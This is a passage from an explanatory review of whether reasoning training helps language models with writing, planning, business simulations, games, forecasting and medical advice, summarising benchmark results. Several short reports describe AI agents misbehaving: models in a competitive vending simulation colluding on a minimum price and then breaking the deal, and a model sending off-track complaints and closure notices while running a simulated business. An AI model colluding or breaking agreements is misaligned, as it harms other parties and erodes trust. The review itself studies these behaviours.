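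The readers also disagreed with one another. Any two of them chose the same story only 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. One reader chose the reasoning model in 80 per cent of pairs and another in 37 per cent. They were not choosing carelessly, since all seven agreed on a few pairs, and most readers' overall choices closely followed their ratings on at least one quality, such as engagement. Their tastes differed, and the stories were too close in quality for there to be a clear favourite.

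The researchers also built a model judge that scored each story on five qualities. On an older set of 97 stories, its scores had matched human ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. On the new stories, it rated the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of 60 pairs.

The judge's preference for GPT-5 is not necessarily a mistake. If four of the seven readers preferred GPT-5's story in every pair, GPT-5 would get 57 per cent of the votes, and a judge that always sided with the majority would choose it every time. The judge's preference for DeepSeek's R1 over V3 is harder to defend, because it chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs while the readers leaned toward V3, and it agreed with them only 30 per cent of the time.

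*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in a blind comparison of stories by people and by models. The model judge favoured the model-written stories, and its scores differed significantly from human readers' scores on all 11 dimensions of creativity. On some dimensions it gave every model-written story the same score, so those scores could not be used to rank the models. Other judges may do better, but these results are a reason to distrust small differences in model-judged writing scores, including the mixed ones that Bhaskar and colleagues reported for creative writing.

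### Turning thinking on and off

Some models can answer with or without a chain of thought, so the same model can be compared in both modes, which blind tests of different models do not allow. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three pairs of models on two writing tests and two mathematics tests, using language models to score the writing.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-30B, no thinking | Qwen3-30B, thinking | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
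|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 71.2 | 71.8 | 78.2 | 79.1 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| HelloBench | 71.9 | 72.2 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 78.0 |
| MATH500 | 86.8 | 96.4 | 88.2 | 97.5 | 92.2 | 98.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.9 | 67.3 | 24.6 | 73.9 | 43.9 | 87.5 |

The two Qwen3-8B columns are the cleanest comparison because they come from one network, prompted either to think or not to think. The other pairs are separately trained models. With thinking, Qwen3-8B's AIME score more than tripled, but its score on WritingBench, which covers professional as well as literary writing, rose by only 0.6 points.

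The low starting score on AIME exaggerates the contrast, but Qwen3-8B scored 86.8 on MATH500 without thinking, and thinking still removed almost three-quarters of its errors. On WritingBench, thinking closed about 4 per cent of the gap between Qwen3-8B and GPT-5, which scored 85.9.

This experiment measures the benefit of thinking before answering, not the effect of reasoning training. Both Qwen3-8B columns come from a model that had already received that training, so any resulting improvement or damage to its prose would appear in both.

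To find out why thinking helped so little, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in the models' chains of thought. On MATH500, checking answers and backtracking often led to correct solutions. On writing tasks, the same models mostly set subgoals and rarely checked a draft or abandoned an idea.

This is a problem for the general-skill view, which expects such habits to carry over from mathematics to writing.

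### Training models to revise

Liu and colleagues then tried to teach the missing habits directly. A writer model produced a draft, and a judge model scored it against a rubric and explained what was wrong. The writer restated the criticism as its own thoughts and revised the draft. The team kept only revisions that raised the score and used 3,000 of the resulting examples for supervised fine-tuning.

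In the reinforcement learning that followed, a judge compared each final answer with a strong reference answer. A second reward scored the revisions described in the chain of thought. Each revision scored +1 if the model found a real fault, proposed a suitable repair and made it in the final text, and −1 if the model failed at any of these steps. This second reward applied only if the final answer at least tied with the reference, which made it harder for the model to get credit for a show of self-criticism.

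Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 80.7 after fine-tuning and to 83.8 after reinforcement learning. A comparison model with ordinary distilled examples and reinforcement learning, but no special training in revision, reached 80.2, so most of the 12-point gain probably came from good examples and rewards for writing rather than from revision. Some of the gain may also reflect similar preferences between the model judges that supplied the reward and those that scored the test.

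### DeepWriter

In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2026) started with finished pieces of writing and, without using any rewards, searched for a plan that could have led to each one. Their sources included popular stories from an online writing forum and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg.

The search relies on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text:

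- PPL(y | x, z) = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln p(yₜ | x, z, earlier tokens of y) )

Here x is the request, z is the plan, y is the finished piece and T is its length in tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. If a plan raises each probability to 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2. The search looks for the plan with the lowest perplexity:

1. A language model drafts a plan for the finished piece.
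2. It rewrites one segment of the plan in several ways, adding detail and second thoughts without copying from the piece.
3. The program keeps whichever version, including the original, makes the piece most predictable.
4. The process moves to another segment, and stops when the perplexity is low enough or after ten steps.

The team built 20,000 such examples and mixed them with 17,000 published chains of thought, mainly on mathematics, code and science. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on the mixture to produce DeepWriter-8B. The table compares it with the released Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4o and with versions of DeepWriter that each lack one ingredient. Claude 3.7 graded the responses on WritingBench, and GPT-4o graded those on the story test from HelloBench.

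| Model | Stories | WritingBench, average of six fields | WritingBench, literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.3 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
| DeepWriter-8B | 87.5 | 71.7 | 70.6 |
| DeepWriter with first-draft plans | 84.4 | 68.0 | 65.6 |
| DeepWriter without "hmm" and "wait" in its plans | 82.8 | 69.2 | 62.0 |
| DeepWriter without the writing examples | 73.7 | 62.6 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.6 | 75.6 | 77.9 |

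The version trained without the writing examples learned to reason almost entirely from mathematics, code and science, and it wrote worse than every other model in the table. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a model needs chains of thought suited to writing. But removing those examples also removed all 20,000 finished pieces, so the model had far fewer examples of good writing to imitate. It also learned by supervised fine-tuning, so its scores do not show what RLVR would do.

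The row with first-draft plans is better evidence that thinking matters. That version trained on the same finished pieces with less refined plans, and it averaged nearly 4 points lower on WritingBench. A version trained on the finished pieces without plans would have shown how much planning adds to ordinary imitation.

Training on writing may not transfer widely either. *COIG-Writer* (2025) reports that training on Chinese creative writing and the thought processes behind it improved models' creative writing in Chinese but made it worse in English.

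### What Altman said about GPT-5.2

At a developer town hall in January 2026, a questioner raised complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "I think we just screwed that up." Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports his explanation that OpenAI had "limited bandwidth" and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. TechRadar quotes the same answer.

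Altman was describing a trade-off of effort, not claiming that training on code had damaged the model's prose. He hoped that later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5. He gave no measurements, and the two models differ in much more than the amount of reasoning training.

His answer counts slightly against the strongest version of the general-skill view. If better reasoning reliably produced better writing, OpenAI could have neglected writing in GPT-5.2 without users complaining.

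### Taste and voice

In a May 2025 interview with Patel, Sholto Douglas, who worked on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said he thought AI was more likely "in some respects" to win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because Nobel-winning work has "more layers of verifiability". A chemist can test whether a compound forms and then whether it has the predicted effect, but a novelist has no comparable way to test a chapter. Douglas also counted AI that only gives substantial help with prize-winning research, so his comparison sets a lower bar for science than for fiction.

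Douglas also described a friend at an AI company who had tried to teach models to write. The friend struggled to hire writers who had taste and did not encourage "slop", meaning formulaic machine prose. The effort worked to some degree, partly, Douglas thought, because the friend had reduced the number of people giving feedback. The anecdote is second-hand, but it fits with how much the seven student readers disagreed. A reward that averages many people's tastes may favour stories that few people dislike over stories that some love.

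Training a model on an author's books, rather than on reasoning problems, can change its voice. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a storytelling tool developed with writers, reviews earlier research in which writers complained of clichés, missing subtext and predictable endings. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned models on the works of particular authors. Judges with graduate training in creative writing, who did not know the source of each passage, found that the models could write short prose in those authors' styles.

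Without such training, models still have recognisable styles. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the best model at identifying authors was right about 60 per cent of the time when picking which of 34 models had written a single text. A recognisable style isn't necessarily good, and may just be a set of habits that readers soon tire of.

### Loss of variety

Training with rewards can also make a model's stories more alike. When developers penalise departures from a reference model, the policy that best balances reward and penalty is:

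- new probability of a story ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a story a happy or a sad ending, and a reward model scores the happy one 1.0 and the sad one 0.8. With β at 0.1, the happy ending becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the sad one. The model would then write the happy ending 88 per cent of the time, although its score was only 0.2 higher.

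A verifier gives two correct solutions the same reward, so in theory RLVR doesn't change their relative probability. This suggests that preference training is more likely to reduce variety in fiction than training on mathematics is. In practice, RLVR may also reduce variety, because it reinforces only the solutions that the model happens to generate during training.

Patel raised this possibility with Douglas, citing a study from Tsinghua University in which base models given enough attempts at a problem did as well as reasoning models. The result suggested that reinforcement learning had only made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. Douglas replied that the study had probably used far less computing power for reinforcement learning than had gone into the base models. He thought more training with a clean reward could add new abilities.

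A narrower range of outputs may do little harm in mathematics, where one correct solution is enough, but a novelist who asks for twenty plots needs them to differ. To measure the loss of variety, researchers would have to collect many stories from each prompt before and after RLVR and count the distinct plots in each set. The blind test of short stories used only one story per premise from each model, so it could not show whether a second attempt would have repeated the first.

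### Which parts of writing improve

The blind test only partly supports the common expectation that reasoning helps with structure and consistency but not with voice or emotional effect. Its readers also chose between the stories on five qualities, and the table shows how often they chose the reasoning model's story, as a percentage with 95 per cent intervals.

| Quality | R1 against V3 | GPT-5 against GPT-4o | GPT-5, longer thinking, against GPT-4o |
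|---|---|---|---|
| Provoking emotion | 61.4 (51.2–71.6) | 70.7 (58.4–83.3) | 62.9 (46.2–79.7) |
| Empathy | 52.9 (35.2–71.2) | 68.6 (56.2–84.1) | 69.3 (57.7–84.4) |
| Engagement | 39.3 (22.0–54.9) | 58.6 (47.2–70.2) | 65.0 (50.1–80.7) |
| Authenticity | 47.9 (33.5–61.8) | 55.7 (36.6–75.9) | 52.1 (28.4–75.2) |
| Narrative complexity | 58.6 (47.2–71.3) | 55.0 (38.7–72.1) | 52.9 (33.1–73.5) |

Five of the 15 intervals exclude 50 per cent, compared with about one expected by chance. All five favour the reasoning model, and four concern emotion or empathy. The reasoning models show no clear gain in any match-up on narrative complexity, the quality closest to structure, or on authenticity, the quality closest to voice. R1's stories provoked more emotion than V3's, but readers leaned toward V3's as more engaging.

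The evidence for better structure and consistency comes mainly from expository writing. After Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to revise, its research reports covered 72.5 per cent of the key points, up from 63.8, and contradicted slightly fewer of them. The team distinguishes matters of taste, which have no agreed standard, from faults that a judge can point to, such as repetition, wrong citations or a misread request. A model can find such faults by rereading its draft. But these reports improved through practice at writing and revising, so the result does not show that training on mathematics would have the same effect.

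A model can improve pacing or subtext through revision only if it notices what is wrong with them, and thinking does not reliably help it notice. *LitVISTA* (2026) tests how well models analyse the structure of literary narratives. Thinking substantially improved GPT-5.1's overall results but made those of DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worse or less consistent. This fits Brown's suggestion that thinking helps most when a good answer is easy to recognise. A model can often tell that a report is missing a section but may not be able to tell that an ending is predictable.

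## Whether reasoning models plan and strategise better

Many faults in a plan are easy to recognise once someone looks for them, such as a train that leaves before the traveller's flight lands or wedding costs that exceed the budget. If Brown is right that thinking helps most when good answers are easy to recognise, reasoning models should improve more at planning than at fiction.

The evidence varies with the kind of planning tested. In formal planning, the rules, starting position and goal are all written down, and a program can check every step. Practical planning, such as organising a holiday, starts from a request that leaves much unstated. Strategy also involves other people or agents, who react to what the planner does.

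### Blocksworld and its disguise

Blocksworld is a standard toy problem in AI planning. Blocks stand on a table in stacks, and a hand can move one block at a time, but only if no other block is on top of it. The task is to turn one arrangement into another. If A sits on B and the goal is to put B on A, the plan has four steps: unstack A, put it down, pick up B, and stack it on A.

*PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests, includes Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version of the block-stacking task. Picking up a block becomes "Attack", putting it down "Succumb", stacking "Overcome" and unstacking "Feast". Under the prompt's rules, a player can Attack an object only if Province and Planet are true of it and Harmony is true in general. In the original, these mean that the block has nothing on top, the block is on the table, and the hand is empty. The four-step plan above becomes Feast,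 Succumb, Attack, Overcome.

The disguise tests whether a model works from the stated rules or relies on familiar words. It makes no difference to classical planners, programs that search systematically through possible actions, because they don't use the names' meanings. A model that reasons purely from the rules should also lose little accuracy.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview on both the plain and disguised versions of Blocksworld within a week of the model's release. The 600 problems had three to five blocks and needed 2 to 16 steps. The best earlier model, Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6 per cent of the plain problems, and no earlier model had reached 5 per cent on the disguised ones. GPT-4 solved only 10 per cent of the disguised problems even when it was given the translation back into ordinary Blocksworld terms. o1-preview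 solved 97.8 per cent of the plain problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. When random strings replaced the disguised words, it still solved 37.3 per cent.

o1-preview was less successful with long plans, solving only 23.6 per cent of 110 larger, undisguised problems that needed at least 20 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal. The model identified 27 as impossible and wrote complete plans, all necessarily wrong, for 54. o1-preview cost $42.12 per hundred problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. A classical planner solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each.

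### Formal planning since o1

Newer models can solve much harder problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per task. The table shows how many tasks each system solved.

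| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition, and nearly as many when the names were random. Its chains of thought show that it often recognised the domain despite the random names. It identified Sokoban, for example, from the structure of a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. But this recognition explains little of its success, because random names reduced its score by seven tasks both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134).

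A drop in score when problems are disguised does not measure memorisation alone. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models to write programs that could solve every problem in a domain. The models sometimes did better with meaningless symbols than with ordinary words.

The original PlanBench problems are now nearly solved. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent on four PlanBench datasets, two of them disguised, without help from a classical planner. Models that answer without thinking have done far worse on formal planning. *LexiCon* (2025) added temporal constraints to planning problems, and none of the four non-thinking models it tested found an optimal plan for any problem with more than one constraint.

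Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably came from GPT-5's training in reasoning. That is plausible, especially since DeepSeek-R1 also did far better than GPT-4.1. But reasoning training can include much more than mathematics and code. R1's training problems included logic puzzles, and developers can train a model on Blocksworld itself, because a program can check the answers.

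Training directly on planning works well. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a planning program brought a large gain on Mystery Blocksworld. The model also improved at trip planning and calendar scheduling, which it was not trained on. Evidence that training on mathematics alone improves formal planning is much weaker, since the ACPBench gain that Huan and colleagues measured may mostly reflect answer format.

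### Travel and shopping with thinking on and off

Practical planning offers a cleaner comparison because researchers have tested the same models with thinking on and off. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. In the travel tasks, a model must look up trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and opening hours, then write a minute-by-minute itinerary with a budget. In the shopping tasks, it must fill a cart with the right products, sometimes combining coupons to get the lowest total. The researchers adjusted the databases so that each task has a single best solution.

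The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved completely. Seed-1.8 used minimal thinking rather than none in the "off" columns.

| Model | Travel, off | Travel, on | Shopping, off | Shopping, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.4 | 35.0 | 8.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 | 22.7 | 45.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 43.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.1 | 7.6 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
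| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.0 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 10.6 | 42.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 14.2 | 27.5 |
| Seed-1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 40.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 34.1 |

Thinking improved scores on shopping tasks for eight of the nine models and on travel tasks for seven. The other two scored zero on travel tasks with and without thinking. Claude Opus 4.5 solved more than three times as many travel tasks with thinking but did not improve on shopping tasks. It also made slightly fewer tool calls per travel task (72.9 instead of 79.5), so thinking appears to have replaced some trial and error.

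The scoring makes some of these gains look more dramatic than they are. A travel plan counts as correct only if it passes eight groups of common-sense checks and meets every personal request. GPT-5.2 passed an average of 54.3 per cent of the groups without thinking and 88.5 per cent with it. It met all the personal requests in 29.9 and 83.3 per cent of tasks respectively. If the failures were independent of one another, the expected share of perfect plans would be:

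- thinking off: 0.543⁸ × 0.299 = 0.2%
- thinking on: 0.885⁸ × 0.833 = 31%

The actual figures were 0.4 and 35.0 per cent. GPT-5.2 became considerably more reliable at each part of planning a trip, rather than going from being unable to plan one to planning one well. Small differences in reliability multiply when every part has to be right.

Even so, thinking helped far more here than it did with writing. This supports Brown's suggestion, since a model can often tell that two activities overlap or that a plan is over budget. But, as with the writing tests, comparing results with thinking on and off does not show whether the models learned to check an itinerary from mathematics, from code, or from practice on similar tasks with search tools.

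### Needs that the user does not state

Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking on. They counted 107 violations of implicit constraints, such as trying to book four people on a flight with two seats left, and 153 failures to make the whole plan work together, including overlapping activities and missed coupon combinations. A single attempt could contain several errors.

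In these examples, the missing information was in the database. Inferring a traveller's needs from the kind of person they are is harder. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 types of traveller, including elderly people, disabled people and families with children. Each type needs particular facilities that the request does not list, and a program checks whether the hotels and other bookings provide them.

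GPT-5.6, the best of 15 models, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2 per cent of the 533 solvable tasks, while the median model did so for 6.6 per cent. GPT-5.6 failed to meet unstated needs in 53.7 per cent of the tasks that had them. Its next most common fault, allowing too little time for journeys, affected 13.3 per cent of tasks. It correctly explained the problem with 97 per cent of 267 impossible requests.

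Qi and colleagues found no sign that thinking helped. Kimi-K2-Thinking solved 6.6 per cent of the feasible tasks and Kimi-K2.5 solved 17.1 per cent, but the researchers acknowledge that these are different versions of the model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of thinking. The test also allowed only 15 non-exempt tool calls, whereas GPT-5.2 made about 224 calls per travel task in *DeepPlanning*. A model that can look up little information has less opportunity to benefit from checking its plan.

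Both benchmarks simplify unstated needs. Even in *TREK*, the correct facilities come from a fixed list. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) contrasts formal planning, which assumes the constraints are known, with real travel planning, in which people discover and revise their preferences as they plan and also negotiate with their companions. A couple who ask for a cheap week at the beach may see the prices and realise they would prefer three days in a city. A good travel agent might suggest this, but a benchmark with one correct itinerary would mark it wrong.

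### Running a simulated business

Business simulations test planning over longer periods and in less predictable conditions. *Business Arena* (2026) points out that business decisions affect one another, their results arrive late, and no single course of action is correct. It adds that realistic simulated markets are hard to score, while simple ones leave out much of what makes business difficult.

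The best-known simulation is Vending-Bench, made by the company Andon Labs. A model runs a vending machine, choosing products, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the current version, in which each model runs the business for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

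Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, far more than the models do. It calculated this figure rather than observing a person play, assuming that a good player would analyse the first two months of sales, find the best selection of products and then make about $206 a day.

Some of the failures in the original test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), had little to do with business skill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed in its best run that sales rose at weekends, but in its shortest run it could not restock the machine, searched for a support team that did not exist, and sent a formal notice that the business was about to close. When the daily fees continued, it sent an emergency complaint about "unauthorized fees". The researchers, quoted in The Decoder, said every model had runs that went off course after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got caught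 in a loop. A larger context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) did not prevent these failures.

More recent models can earn large profits, but not reliably. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran an online shop for a simulated year, five times, starting with 100,000 each time. GPT-5.6 Sol increased that amount about 14-fold, yet ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs, GPT-5.5 as early as day 17, before receiving any revenue.

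The same GPT-5.5 was the most successful model in *RetailBench* (2026), which simulates a supermarket. It finished with a net worth of 24,351, or 19 per cent of the 131,510 that an "oracle-style" reference policy achieved. Since the study reports only each model's best run, typical results were presumably worse. Surviving to the end was a poor guide to how well a model had managed prices and stock.

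Comparisons with people are rare. *MerchantBench* (2026) includes three human players, but none had run an online shop, so beating them would not show that a model can strategise like an expert.

These simulations also involve less strategy than they seem to. In *E-Commerce Bench*, a fixed program decides every price and concession a supplier offers, and a language model only puts the decision into words. The model being tested can learn the program's patterns without facing an opponent that tries to predict its next move.

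*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a competitive version of Vending-Bench in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on a busy street and exchanged emails under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The episode shows that models can make and break agreements, but one contest among three models cannot show whether reasoning training made them better strategists.

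The rankings in the other simulations have the same limitation because they compare finished models. Developers can also train models on simulations like these, because a program can read the final bank balance. A higher score may therefore come from practice at running simulated shops rather than from training on mathematics. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that final results alone reveal little about why a model succeeded.

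### Training on games

Studies of games allow better control because researchers can test the same base model before and after training. But most of these studies train models on games and test whether they reason better on other tasks, which is the reverse of transfer from mathematics to strategy.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a simple betting card game and a negotiation game in which players trade resources. One model played both sides, so its opponent improved along with it. The model received a reward only at the end of each game, and one side's gain was the other's loss.

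Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so the method compares each result with the average for that role in that game:

- advantage = result − average result for that role

If the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win earns the first player 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 and the second 1 + 0.4 = +1.4. Without this correction, training became unstable. The model's chains of thought shrank to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

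After 400 training steps, the team tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Starting model | Before | Imitating games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
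| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points, but the two models that had already learned to answer questions gained 2 points or less. As with transfer from mathematics to chat, some of the gain probably comes from learning to think at length and finish an answer. This explains only part of the gain, because training against an opponent that moved at random did not improve reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that games teach habits such as considering each case in turn. GPT-4.1 found this habit in about 70 per cent of both the games and the mathematics solutions from late in training.

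The tests on games themselves are better evidence about strategy. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 18.7 per cent of its games across six types, three of which were not used in training. After self-play it won 59.5 per cent. But at tic-tac-toe the base model had won only 17.5 per cent of its games, less than the 24.5 per cent won by a player choosing moves at random. It probably lost many games by making illegal moves or giving answers that the program could not read.

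The instruction-tuned model that Liu and colleagues used for comparison won 57.6 per cent without any of this game training. It won 46.2 per cent of the negotiation games, while the self-play model, which had practised that game, won 33.2 per cent. The instruction-tuned model had therefore learned about as much about these games from ordinary post-training as the base model learned from playing them. This mildly supports the general-skill view, but the comparison cannot show which part of post-training was responsible.

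*Stratagem* (2026) found that models trained on several games outscored models trained on one game in six of nine benchmarks covering mathematics, code and general knowledge. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on Sokoban and Tetris improved performance on other games, on Blocksworld and on a simulated shopping site. In its ranking of 13 models on six video games, the reasoning models o3 and o1 came first and second, although this again compares finished models. Scores on Sokoban and Tetris correlated most strongly with mathematics and coding benchmarks, while scores on a dialogue-heavy courtroom game correlated with language benchmarks.

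None of these studies trained a model only on mathematics or code and then tested it against opponents in an unfamiliar game. The closest evidence is that reasoning models lead the rankings, but several kinds of training could explain their lead.

### Who chooses the goal?

Each of these tests gives the model a goal. Blocksworld specifies the final arrangement of the blocks, *DeepPlanning* has one best itinerary, and Vending-Bench scores the model on how much money it has. Better scores show that a model is more likely to reach a given goal, but not that it has become better at choosing a goal worth pursuing.

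A real business owner may have to decide whether to expand, accept a smaller profit for less risk, or give up and do something else, and that choice can matter more than anything else in the plan. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempt to close its vending business was a failure because it had misunderstood its situation. But a model that closed a failing business for good reasons would also have done badly on Vending-Bench, which scores only the balance at the end of the year.

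## Advice, forecasting and research judgment

People pay advisers, forecasters and research supervisors to help them choose goals as well as reach them. Researchers can score this kind of judgment by waiting to see whether a forecast comes true, marking advice against criteria written by experts, or comparing a model's choices with those of experienced people. The scores depend on human opinion least for forecasts and most for research judgment.

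### Forecasts

People choose and word the questions in a forecasting test, but nobody has to decide whether a forecast was well argued.

Public contests such as ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. But its rank depends on its search tools and how recent its training data is, as well as on its reasoning. To isolate the effect of thinking, researchers would have to give one model the same questions and news articles with thinking on and off.

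Such a test needs many questions, because good forecasters differ by small amounts. Suppose events of some kind happen 80 per cent of the time. One forecaster always says 80 per cent and another always says 70. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

- forecast of 80%: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16
- forecast of 70%: 0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.17

On each question, the second forecaster scores 0.05 worse if the event happens and 0.15 better if it doesn't. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.08, so the average gap of 0.01 reaches two standard errors after about 256 independent questions.

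A good forecaster must also know how far to trust its own conclusions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that current models succeed at more benchmark tasks than earlier ones but are still poor at telling their successes from their failures. This finding is about benchmark tasks rather than world events, but a forecaster with the same weakness would often be confident and wrong, which the Brier score penalizes heavily.

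### Medical advice

Outcomes are usually hard to trace back to a piece of advice, so researchers score advice with rubrics. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports 48,000 criteria in total, or about ten per conversation. GPT-4.1 grades each response against the criteria, and OpenAI found that its grades agreed with doctors' about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

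OpenAI says that answers from GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3 both scored higher on this test than answers written by doctors. GPT-4.1 doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering, so beating the doctors did not require one. GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model, outscored GPT-4o at one twenty-fifth of the cost. Developers had evidently found ways to raise these scores without long chains of thought.

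ICT&Health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?* reports that GPT-5 with longer thinking doubled GPT-4o's accuracy on HealthBench, and that the rate of invented facts in medical answers fell from 15.8 to 1.6 per cent. But the two models differ in much more than thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the model's safety document, describes separate fast and thinking models within GPT-5, and comparing those would reveal more about reasoning.

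A newer test, HealthBench Professional, covers consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's product for clinicians, and 43.7 for doctors with unlimited time and web access. About a third of the examples came from doctors' attempts to expose the models' weaknesses. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, and OpenAI deducted 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 to discourage padding.

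The 15-point lead shows that the model's answers met more of the listed criteria. That is not quite the same as giving better advice, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with other rubrics. A doctor writing to a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows, and can lose points for the omission. HealthBench also doesn't measure what happens to patients who act on the advice.

Average scores can also hide dangerous failures. Leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that their worst-case performance was a third lower. They remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

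### Knowing when not to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice when they can't give a definite answer. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram of body weight, and its owner asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, so a good adviser would ask for it.

The benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack a necessary fact or rest on a false premise, while others have no known answer or depend on personal opinion. The main score is the share of these questions on which a model declines to answer, asks for clarification or points out the problem. A small Llama model judged the responses, with 88 per cent accuracy on a sample labelled by people.

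Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, abstained 24 per cent less on average than the chat models they came from. Both had learned from example chains of thought, so this result is weak evidence about RLVR. The Tulu 3 models offer a closer test because their developers released a copy from each stage of training. In most categories, abstention improved with supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, then fell after the final stage, RLVR on mathematics and checkable instructions.

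Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward is responsible, and the way RLVR scores answers supports this. If a verifier compares the final answer with a known number, a model that points out a missing fact always scores 0, while one that invents the fact and guesses sometimes scores 1. If every training problem has an answer, training never rewards the model for declining to give one.

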